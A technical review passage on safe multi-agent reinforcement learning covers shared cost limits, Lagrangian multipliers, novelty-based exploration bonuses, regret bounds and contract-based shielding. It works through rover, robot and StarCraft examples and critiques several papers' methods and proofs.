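Agents can incur costs without such a coincidence. A rover can hit a rock on its own, so the learner gets data about costs from the first episode, while the reward is still unknown. The multiplier can therefore rise before the team finds any reward to offset the penalty.

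Even a rover that knew the reward might stop travelling, because each rover that becomes more cautious gives the others less reason to travel. Suppose a successful meeting earns 10 and each trip causes 0.2 collisions on average. If the other two rovers each go with probability 0.2, a trip by the third raises the expected reward by $10\times0.2^2=0.4$, so the trip is worthwhile if the multiplier is below 2. If the others each go with probability 0.1, the trip adds only 0.1 and is worthwhile only if the multiplier is below 0.5.

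Once all three rovers stand still, costs are below the limit and the multiplier falls back to zero. But a rover that then sets out alone gets no reward, so the lower multiplier gives it no reason to go.

### A multiplier that rises too early

Shmueli and Shperberg observed a similar trap in an eight-on-eight StarCraft battle. In one test, they replaced the usual multiplier update with PID control, which responds to the current violation, its running total and its latest change. With a limit of zero losses and settings chosen for the running robots, a cost of 8 immediately added 8 to the multiplier.

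The multiplier passed 8 within 600 steps, and the agents learned to avoid combat, as they did with a fixed multiplier of 5. Avoiding combat also incurs the maximum cost of 8, so the multiplier stayed high, and the team was winning no battles at the end of training. With the usual update, the multiplier started near zero and reached only 0.54 after 100,000 steps, when the team was winning 95% of its battles.

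A fixed multiplier of 1 worked at least as well, so penalizing costs from the start is not harmful in itself. The evidence comes from one battle with three runs per setting.

Robots that earn a reward for every bit of forward movement can gradually learn to move from a standstill. On Ant 2×4, MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 439 after 1 million steps to 1,580 after 10 million, and MACPO's rose from 268 to 798. Shmueli and Shperberg did not run these algorithms without the constraint, so it is unclear how much of the slow start it caused. The rovers cannot learn gradually in this way, because they earn no more with two rovers at the site than with none.

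### Random actions or new places

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) proposes E2C, a method that gives agents a bonus for exploring. E2C adds this bonus to a Lagrangian version of MAPPO similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The usual way to encourage exploration is to reward policy entropy, which measures how random an agent's actions are:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

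Random actions are an inefficient way to reach new places. A robot in a corridor that chooses left or right by coin toss at every step has the highest possible policy entropy, but after 100 steps it is only about eight cells from its starting point on average. A robot that always goes right visits 100 new cells in the same time, even though its policy entropy is zero.

Random departures from the plan also become more likely as a team grows. If each of three rovers independently departs from its plan in 10% of steps, at least one does so in 27% of steps. These departures cause collisions near obstacles or other rovers, which raises the multiplier.

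E2C instead rewards observation entropy, which is high when an agent's observations are spread over many different situations. It estimates how new an observation $o$ is in one of two ways:

$$b(o)=\frac{1}{n(o)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad b(o)=\log\big(D_k(o)+1\big).$$

The count-based bonus on the left depends on $n(o)$, the number of times the agent has made observation $o$ in the current episode. The bonus is 1 the first time and 0.1 the tenth. This bonus suits the rovers because E2C groups their observations into a few classes. For more detailed observations that never repeat exactly, E2C uses the nearest-neighbour bonus on the right, where $D_k(o)$ is the distance to the $k$-th most similar observation in the episode. The bonus is about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 and about 1.8 at a distance of 5.

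Either bonus gives a stationary rover a reason to move regardless of what its teammates do. In the example above, a trip that adds nothing to the expected reward becomes worthwhile if it earns a bonus of 0.3 and the multiplier is below 1.5. When costs are within the limit and the multiplier falls, the bonus has more influence and the agents start exploring again.

### One multiplier or many

In one version of E2C, each agent has its own cost limit, its own multiplier and a cost critic that uses local information. In the other, the team has a single limit and multiplier, and the cost critic uses information from all agents. The local critics are easier to scale because their input does not grow with the number of agents, but they may not capture how agents cause costs together.

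In the experiments, each agent's limit was the team limit divided by the number of agents. With a team limit of 20 collisions, each of six rovers was allowed about 3.3. A rover that needs more than its share cannot take what the others leave unused.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested E2C on six kinds of task, with 10 training runs per method. In the rover tasks, teams of 6, 8 or 10 had to observe sites that required 3 or 4 rovers at once. They received a reward only at the end of an episode, and each collision had a cost. Both versions of E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO, at roughly half the cost. The team version did better than the individual version as the number of rovers grew, including with 10 rovers and 4 per site.

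Another test with six rovers compared the two kinds of entropy. With two rovers required per site and a strict limit of 2, constrained MAPPO with policy entropy earned the least reward because the agents kept breaking the limit and their multipliers kept growing. Constrained MAPPO without an entropy bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but earned much less reward. When sites required four rovers and the limit was looser, both baselines made some progress, but E2C still earned more.

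In the particle tasks, three agents moved around a plane with an opponent that was also learning. In physical deception, where both sides try to reach the same landmark, all methods ended with similar rewards, but the team version of E2C reached them in about half the steps. In the other two tasks, the agents had to either reach a landmark while the opponent pushed them away or catch a faster opponent. The constrained baselines explored little early in training and learned to stay still to avoid collisions, so they failed at these tasks. E2C learned to complete both at low cost, with no clear difference between its two versions. It also had higher rewards and lower costs than the baselines on Ant 2×4 and HalfCheetah 2×3.

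These results suggest that a novelty bonus helps constrained teams, but they don't show how much of the original difficulty came from the constraints. Measuring that would require testing the same bonus without constraints, and the experiments don't include that test. If the bonus helped an unconstrained team just as much, the problem would be a lack of exploration in general.

In the rover tasks, E2C also multiplied the bonus by the value of the site a rover had found. A lone rover therefore received a larger bonus at a more valuable site, even before enough others had arrived. Part of the gain may come from this added information about site value rather than from novelty.

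The limits in the rover tasks are also hard to interpret. The paper defines costs as 0 or 1 per step and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so the discounted total cannot exceed 10. Since the team limits in the main rover tasks ranged from 20 to 75, they must apply to some other total, probably the number of collisions per episode.

### A bound with one moving agent

Aydeniz and colleagues also state a bound on how much the team's cost can rise when the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$. It has the same form as MACPO's bound for individual costs, including the factor $\nu$, which is zero when the discount factor is zero:

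$$V_c(\bar\pi)\le V_c(\pi)+L_c(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{N}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h).$$

The term $L_c(\bar\pi^i)$ is the expected cost advantage if agent $i$ uses its new policy and the others keep their old ones. This makes sense with individual costs because each agent's cost depends directly only on its own action. A team cost depends on everyone's actions, but the bound includes the direct effect of only one agent's change.

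A task with a single step shows the problem. Two robots each decide whether to enter a doorway, and the team's cost is 1 if both enter. The discount factor is 0, so $\nu=0$ and the last term disappears. At first, each robot enters with probability 0.1, and the expected cost is 0.01. Robot 1 then raises its probability to 0.9, for which the bound is

$$0.01+(0.9\times0.1-0.01)=0.09.$$

If robot 2 keeps its old policy, the expected cost is exactly 0.09. If robot 2 also raises its probability to 0.9, the expected cost is 0.81, nine times the bound. The bound also fails for small changes. If both robots raise their probabilities from 0.1 to 0.11, the expected cost is 0.0121 and the bound is 0.011.

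A positive discount factor brings back the last term but does not fix the bound, because for small changes that term shrinks with the square of the change, while the missing effect of the other agents shrinks only in proportion to the change.

The remedy is to use all the agents' new policies in $L_c$, which gives the correct 0.81 in the example. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use an estimate of this form for the team's reward. It takes states from the old policy and actions from all the new ones, and its error is at most

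$$\frac{4\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,N\alpha,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\alpha$ is the largest change in any agent's policy, measured by total variation distance. The same argument applies to a team cost. The error is zero for a single step, but for ten agents with $\alpha=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 40 times the largest advantage.

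Even a correct bound of this kind only limits the effect of a policy update on cost. It guarantees nothing about exploration. A team that stands still and never changes its policy satisfies the bound at every update, with both sides equal.

### Exploring together

E2C calculates each agent's bonus from that agent's own observations. A rover therefore earns the full bonus for entering an area that a teammate has just searched, and no extra bonus for arriving at a site with others. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) tested how well teams perform with such individual bonuses, but without cost limits.

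Individual bonuses worked moderately well with two sites and teams of 6, 8 or 10 rovers, where each site required half the team. The bonuses failed with a single distant site and teams of three to six rovers, where the whole team had to be at the site at once. The rovers clustered in the same areas instead of spreading out to search. The rover tasks used to test E2C always had spare rovers, so its success on them may not carry over to tasks that require the whole team.

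Aydeniz and colleagues succeeded in these harder tasks by rewarding each agent for its contribution to the team's exploration. Their method starts from the quantity

$$\log p(o_t^i\mid o_t^{-i})-\log p(o_{t-1}^i\mid o_t^{-i}),$$

where $o_t^i$ is agent $i$'s current observation and $o_t^{-i}$ are its teammates' observations. This compares the team's current situation with one in which agent $i$ had stayed where it was a step earlier. The method estimates each probability by counting similar observations from the same episode.

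The paper's explanation does not quite match its algorithm. According to the paper, an agent gets a larger reward when its observation fits well with those of its teammates. But the algorithm reverses the sign of the difference before turning it into a reward. If the agent's new position has two similar observations and its old one has eight, the reward is about 1.5; if the counts are swapped, it is about 0.3. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for moving to less familiar places, and its teammates matter only because their observations help determine which observations count as similar. The method clearly improved exploration over 10 runs per task, but perhaps not for the reason given in the paper.

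### How large a bonus

If the bonus is too small, the team may never find a rare joint strategy. If it is too large, agents leave positions where their teammates need them. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust its weight to the team's recent average return $\bar R$:

$$\beta=\beta_{\min}+\frac{\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min}}{1+e^{\kappa(\bar R-R_{\text{target}})}}.$$

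The weight stays near $\beta_{\max}$ while the team's return is low, then falls as the return passes the target. This would keep encouraging a stationary team to explore, but the rule ignores costs.

Oh and colleagues also weight each agent's bonus separately, based on the square of the bonus's mean divided by its variance. An agent whose bonus has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 4, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.25 and explores less. The method had or tied for the highest return on all seven tasks in the paper. However, an agent's bonus can fluctuate because what the agent sees depends on its teammates, and in some tasks the agents with fluctuating bonuses may be the ones that most need to explore together.

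### A constraint that serves exploration

Son and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by making exploration the objective and task reward the constraint. Their method, EFXplorer, maximises the agents' exploration bonuses subject to

$$V(\pi)\ge V(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the team's previous policy. This constraint is not a safety limit. It keeps exploration from undoing what the team has already learned.

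The method uses the epigraph form, a standard way to rewrite a constrained problem with an extra variable. Here each agent $i$ has a variable $z^i$, which sets how much exploration bonus it should collect in an episode. Son and colleagues call it a budget, but it is a target, not a cap. At each step, the method compares two numbers:

$$\min\big\{A(s,a),\ S^i\big\}.$$

Agent $i$ learns from the task reward if the task advantage of the team's action is smaller than the amount by which the agent's expected bonus for the rest of the episode exceeds what remains of its target. Otherwise it learns from the exploration bonus.

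Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.5 and an exploration surplus of 2. EFXplorer uses the −0.5 and makes the action less likely, whereas a simple sum with a weight of 1 would give 1.5 and make it more likely. If the task advantage is 1 and the surplus is 0.3, the agent learns from the bonus, because the task is going well and its exploration surplus is small.

After each round of training, the method selects the episodes whose task return was above a running reference level. Of these, it takes the one with the most exploration and moves the agents' targets part of the way towards the bonuses they earned in it. If no episode qualifies, the targets stay the same.

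The bonus measures how long it would take an agent to reach its current state from the closest state it has already visited in the episode. A robot that only moves back and forth therefore receives only a small bonus.

Son and colleagues prove that the task reward cannot fall if every joint action the new policy might take has a non-negative advantage under the old one. EFXplorer only improves an average over sampled steps and does not enforce this condition, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm.

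In experiments on three groups of cooperative tasks, EFXplorer generally achieved higher returns than earlier exploration methods. The table compares it with two other ways of combining the same objectives. In the tag task, six agents chase two others, and in the wheel task, four agents turn a heavy rod at a set speed. Returns are averages over five settings with five runs each, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a reference performance scores 1. The table also lists the step at which the average return first reached 0.8.

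| Method | Tag: final return | Tag: steps to 0.8 | Wheel: final return | Wheel: steps to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.99 | 11.7 million | 1.00 | 2.6 million |
| Lagrangian | 0.69 | Never | 0.42 | 5.5 million |
| EFXplorer | 1.00 | 11.3 million | 1.00 | 2.3 million |

EFXplorer's lead over the weighted sum is small here, partly because Son and colleagues chose two tasks on which a well-tuned sum does equally well. The Lagrangian results may be weak evidence about multipliers in general. The multiplier responded to the average task advantage, which is zero by definition when taken over a policy's own actions. If Son and colleagues measured this average on data from the current policy, the multiplier would barely have moved from its starting value.

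EFXplorer had a much larger advantage in a simulated battle of five units against six. After 20 million steps, its return was 0.80 and it won 60% of battles, while weighted sums with two different weights had returns of about 0.3. EFXplorer's units stayed in a group and drew a few enemies forward at a time. Units trained with the larger weight split up or attacked different targets, and died early.

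A strict constraint can also stop exploration. Son and colleagues tested a version based on earlier safety methods, which carries the worst shortfall at any step back to all earlier steps in the episode. In a task where four agents must push a heavy package together, this version made no progress at any setting tested, because it counted every temporary drop in task advantage as a serious violation. EFXplorer learned the task. It compares advantages that include later rewards, so an action can lower the reward now if it is likely to increase rewards later.

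None of these tasks has a cost limit, and Son and colleagues leave combining exploration with safety constraints to future work. The rule for raising the targets could also fail when rewards require several agents at once. If every episode earns zero and the reference level is also zero, no episode qualifies. Three rovers that have never met at the site would therefore keep their initial exploration targets. In the package task, agents whose targets stayed at their initial values explored less and earned less.

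## Can a team explore without breaking the shared constraint?

Novelty bonuses make a team explore more, but they do not limit how much the team violates the shared constraint while exploring. Such limits are well understood for a single agent. Some learners may violate the constraint as long as the total violation grows slowly. Others must satisfy it in every episode, and they need a safe policy to start from. In a team, however, two experiments that are each safe alone can break the constraint together.

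### Treating untried actions as cheap

Efroni and colleagues base their main algorithm, OptCMDP, on optimism. Before each episode, the learner uses its data to compute a range of plausible values for every reward, cost and transition probability. It then follows the policy that would be best if the most favourable values were true. These include the lowest plausible costs, so with high probability the learner does not rule out the best feasible policy.

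Suppose a robot may use 10 units of charge per episode, and a new cleaning routine uses 11 on average. After $n$ trials, the robot's estimate is close to 11, with a margin of error of $4/\sqrt n$. After four trials, the lowest plausible use is 9 units, which is within the limit, so the robot keeps using the routine. After 16 trials, the lowest plausible use is 10 units, and the robot soon stops. By then it has exceeded the limit by a total of about 16 units.

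A routine that is only slightly too expensive takes longer to rule out. If the excess is $x$ units per episode, the robot needs about $16/x^2$ trials and uses $16/x$ units too many. Over $K$ episodes, the worst case is an excess of $4/\sqrt K$, which the robot can only just detect by the end. The total excess is then

$$K\times\frac{4}{\sqrt K}=4\sqrt K.$$

For 10,000 episodes, this is 400 units, or 0.04 per episode.

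OptCMDP's bounds on regret and constraint violation both grow as $\sqrt K$, and good episodes can't cancel bad ones in either. A second version of the algorithm replaces the ranges for the transition probabilities with a bonus subtracted from the costs. This makes the linear programme smaller by a factor of about $S$, the number of states, but increases the additive constant in the bounds.

The Lagrangian algorithms need less computation because they solve only ordinary MDPs, but their $\sqrt K$ bounds apply only to net violation, where episodes that stay within the limit can offset those that exceed it. Efroni and colleagues attribute this weakness to the known convergence results for dual gradient methods. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes later single-agent work in which violation without this offsetting also grows more slowly than the number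 of episodes, even if an adversary changes the objective over time.

### Treating untried actions as expensive

A learner that must never exceed the limit needs to know a safe policy before it starts, because it has no data in the first episode and any other policy might exceed the limit. In later episodes, it has to assume the highest plausible costs when it plans, but it can still be optimistic about rewards.

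A team can explore within a limit on expected use by mixing a safe policy with a promising one. Suppose the limit is 10 units, the safe policy uses 4, and the promising policy might use up to 16. If the team chooses between them with a fair coin toss before the episode, its expected use is at most 10. Once more data have lowered the promising policy's highest plausible use to 12, the team can choose it with probability 0.75.

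Here, as in most of this work, the limit applies only to expected use, so a robot that draws the promising policy may still use 16 units in that episode.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, compare the price of this caution across methods. For general cost limits, the best earlier method in their comparison, DOPE from 2022, has zero violation with high probability and regret of order

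$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^2AK},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $A$ the number of actions and $\kappa$ the slack that the known safe policy leaves under the limit. Halving the slack doubles this bound, so reaching the same average regret takes four times as many episodes.

Li and colleagues' own method, StepMix, applies to a narrower kind of constraint, in which the expected reward of every episode must stay above a floor. It mixes the action probabilities of a baseline policy and an optimistic one at each step. With $\kappa$ now the baseline's margin above the floor and $\Delta_0$ its distance below the best reward, the regret is of order

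$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2}.$$

The first term has the best possible order even without a constraint. The second does not grow with $K$, so safety adds a negligible amount over a long run. A learner without a baseline policy can extract one from old data, provided that an unknown safe policy produced the data and there is enough of it.

Earlier conservative methods first followed the baseline to build up a reserve, then used it to experiment. A limit on every episode rules this out. Efroni and colleagues also write that these methods are too cautious to perform well in practice.

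When the final policy must meet the limit exactly, Liu and colleagues use a simpler form of caution. The learner plans for a limit reduced by a fixed margin, and the regret bound includes a separate term for the reward lost to this margin. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that, for a single agent with continuous dynamics, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the constraint holds throughout learning.

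### Two agents with one margin

Now let two robots share the limit of 10 units, and suppose they know that using 4 units each is safe, which leaves a margin of 2. Either robot can safely test a routine that uses 6 units if the other stays at 4. If both test in the same episode, they use 12 units together. Neither robot has misjudged its own use, so more accurate estimates would not have prevented the overrun.

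The robots can divide the margin and test up to 5 units each, or take turns and test up to 6. Dividing it doesn't work if the new routine needs at least 6 units. Even when smaller tests are possible, taking turns may be faster. If the number of episodes an agent needs grows as $1/\kappa^2$, as in the bound for DOPE, learning takes 100 times as long when ten agents divide the margin, but ten times as long when they take turns. These figures are rough, because the bound is a worst case and each agent's best policy changes as the others learn.

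Experiments and better policies draw on the same margin. If robot 1 discovers that spending 6 units earns more and keeps doing so, the team is at its limit. Robot 2 can then test new routines only if it spends less than 4 units on them, or if robot 1 gives some back. The order in which agents learn can therefore determine which of them gets the resource, even if another could have earned more with it.

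A central learner avoids both problems by treating the team as a single agent and planning all the experiments together, so the single-agent guarantees apply directly. But it needs more episodes because the team has many joint actions. Under the bound for DOPE, ten robots with four actions each need about 262,000 times as many episodes as one robot to reach the same average regret, even if the number of states stays the same. The robots may also need a shared source of randomness to carry out the resulting policy.

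### Exploring in turns

Alatur and colleagues avoid the joint actions by letting one agent explore at a time in a potential game. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The agents start with a joint policy that meets the limit.
2. Each agent in turn looks for its best allowed policy while the others keep theirs fixed.
3. The agents run each proposed change for a number of episodes to estimate how much it gains.
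4. Only the agent with the largest estimated gain changes its policy. If no gain is large enough, the process stops.

During each search, the learning agent can use a single-agent method such as DOPE to keep the team within the limit. The solver must return a policy that meets the limit, because a policy that exceeds it even slightly could leave the team stuck at an unsafe joint policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, $N$ agents need at most $4NH/\varepsilon$ rounds to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash policy.

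Alatur and colleagues give two bounds on the total number of samples. With a simulator that can sample any transition, the leading term is

$$\frac{N\,S\,H^8\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2},$$

and with safe exploration in the environment itself it is

$$\frac{N\,S^2H^{10}\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^5c^2},$$

both up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $A_i$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions, and $\zeta$ and $c$ measure slack. The numbers of actions add up, whereas a joint learner would have to multiply them.

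The other factors are still large. For two robots with four actions each, 100 common states, ten steps, $\varepsilon=1$ and a slack of 1, the expressions give $1.6\times10^{11}$ samples with the simulator and $1.6\times10^{15}$ with safe exploration. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first by 8 and the second by 32. These are upper bounds, so a team may need far fewer samples in practice.

The slack conditions are also hard to meet. A positive $\zeta$ requires the strong form of Slater's condition that Feng and colleagues assume, in which each agent can keep the team below the limit by itself. To explore safely, the learning agent must also have a policy with slack $c$ at the start of every search.

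The initial safe policy must also come from prior knowledge. If the environment is known, budget-coupled agents can find such a policy easily, because each can minimise its own costs. Agents in a shared environment may have to search the joint actions to find one.

Taking turns also limits what the team can discover. If both robots in the lifting example start by lifting slowly, each can test lifting fast only while the other stays slow, so the team never gathers data on both lifting fast at once.

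Alatur and colleagues do not use multipliers for the whole team because their game has a duality gap, with values of 3.09 and 3.5. A variant of the game has no gap, but its best multiplier still allows a policy that breaks the limit, as in the coin example. A single agent's turn has no duality gap, and the version with a simulator uses a primal-dual method there.

The paper's experiments do not test safe exploration, because the agents know the transition probabilities. In one experiment, two agents cross a grid with a limit of 0.1 expected collisions. They start with no collisions and converge to a policy whose expected number of collisions is close to the limit.

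### Learning against an opponent

In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) prove regret bounds for two players with opposite interests under a coupled constraint. Each player has its own state and transition probabilities, so the players affect each other only through the reward and a limit on their combined cost.

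Neither player knows its transition probabilities at first. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

- It estimates each player's transition probabilities and computes a range around the estimates that probably contains the true values.
- It chooses new occupation measures for both players, favouring better rewards and lower costs while staying close to the previous measures.
- It updates a common multiplier by adding the latest excess over the limit, or subtracting the slack.

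Both players pay the same multiplier for their use of the resource. After $T$ episodes of $L$ steps, regret and constraint violation are both at most of order

$$(X+Y)\,L\,\sqrt{T(A+B)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where the players have $X$ and $Y$ states and $A$ and $B$ actions. The numbers of states add up because each player's transitions depend only on its own state and action. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must have fixed averages. Some joint policy must leave slack under the limit, though the players don't need to know it in advance.

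The algorithm does not explore safely in the stricter sense, because its violation bound lets good episodes offset bad ones. The regret bound also doesn't carry over to a team. It compares how well each player's policies and an equilibrium policy do against the equilibrium opponent, and doing well on that measure may mean little for teammates. For example, two robots that need to choose the same door have no regret of this kind if they choose by separate coin tosses, even though they succeed only half the time.

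Ding and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the few studies of cooperative teams in a shared environment lacked theoretical guarantees and did not address exploration. Three searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no regret bound for such a team with a joint constraint and unknown transition probabilities, apart from what follows from treating the team as one agent. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a bound may exist. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites a possibly related 2026 paper on Nash regret in games with an approximate potential. Nash regret measures how much an agent could gain by changing only its own policy, so even a low value would not show that the team is close to its best joint policy.

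### Sharing data without sharing a margin

Regret bounds for cooperative agents are easier to prove in bandit problems, where actions do not change a state. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) considers $N$ agents that exchange data with their neighbours in a network. Each action is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, with expected reward $\theta\cdot x$ and cost $\mu\cdot x$. The vectors $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown but the same for every agent, so all agents can learn from one agent's experiment.

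Every agent knows a safe action with cost $c_0$, below the limit $c$. From the shared data, it works out which other actions are almost certainly safe and chooses the most promising of these. Because this set may exclude the best action at first, the agent has to be more optimistic about rewards than it would be without a limit. The algorithm widens the range of plausible rewards by a factor of

$$1+\frac{2}{c-c_0}.$$

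The factor is 3 when the slack is 1 and 5 when the slack is 0.5. It multiplies the main term of the regret bound, but the bound for the whole network over $T$ rounds is still of order $d\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Without the constraint, agents that never communicated would have a bound of order $dN\sqrt T$. Sharing data therefore reduces the order of the bound tenfold for 100 agents.

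However, the limit applies to each agent's own action, not to the total. One agent's experiment does not reduce another's margin, so the problem of the two robots with 2 spare units does not arise.

In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025), agents observe different local rewards and the network maximises their average. In every round, the expected reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times that of a baseline policy. Collaboration among $N$ agents improves performance by a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, and the safety requirement adds only a lower-order term to the regret. But actions in a bandit problem have no delayed consequences, so the result doesn't cover cases such as a robot's move that becomes dangerous several steps later.

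### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a constraint violation and leaves the agents free to explore the remaining actions. Kushwaha and colleagues note that algorithms often use outside mechanisms of this kind to enforce limits on every step.

For a team, the shield has to determine which combinations of actions to block. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example that matches the two robots with 2 spare units. Each agent chooses action 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If action 0 uses 4 units and action 1 uses 6, that combination uses 12.

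A central shield can allow the other three combinations, but it needs to receive both agents' choices before they act. Separate shields that allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does would leave both agents with action 0, so the team could never use (1, 0), even if that were the best combination.

Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, in which each agent takes on an obligation the others can rely on. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either action. The contract assigns the spare units to agent 1, and neither agent has to communicate while acting.

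Before learning starts, the method tests each candidate contract:

1. It checks that the agents' obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It lists all combinations of environment states and the status of each obligation, and removes those in which an agent has already broken its obligation.
3. It removes every combination from which the agents have no separate sets of allowed actions that are certain to keep them among the remaining combinations.
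4. It repeats step 3 until nothing changes. The contract is valid if the starting point remains.

Each agent then receives its own list of allowed actions for every situation. Every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, so the lists cannot allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1) without also allowing (1, 1). Adalat and colleagues prove that agents who follow the lists never break the safety rule, during training or afterwards. This guarantee holds for every possible course of events, unlike the limits on expected cost in the regret bounds.

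The team also has to learn which valid contract earns the most reward. A bandit algorithm tries one contract for a block of episodes, records the average reward, and favours contracts that have done well recently or that it has seldom tried. It gives older results less weight because the agents' policies keep improving. The team may change contracts only between episodes, since a state that is safe under one contract may not be safe under another.

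This approach needs a lot of information in advance. The safety rule must be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robots never overload the cable". The method also needs a finite model that includes every possible next state, though it doesn't need the transition probabilities. If the model omits a transition that can occur, the guarantee no longer holds. Each agent must also be able to tell from its own observations which of its actions are allowed.

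The team can reach the best safe reward only if one of the contracts permits the best policy. Even then, Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the bandit algorithm will settle on that contract, and they give no regret bound. Searching for contracts also takes work. In the largest problems, the method examined up to 12,001 candidates and found up to 390 valid ones.

The experiments covered six cooperative tasks. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it arrives. Ordinary separate shields keep the runner out of the doorways because a door holder might leave its plate. A contract that commits the holders to staying lets the runner through.

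In tasks where ordinary separate shields could enforce the safety rule, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using those shields, and nearly as much as a centrally shielded team. In three other tasks, including the one with the doors, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the full rule. The rules tested all prohibit certain events. Adalat and colleagues leave rules about quantities and probabilities to future work, so their method does not yet cover a limit on a team's expected spending.
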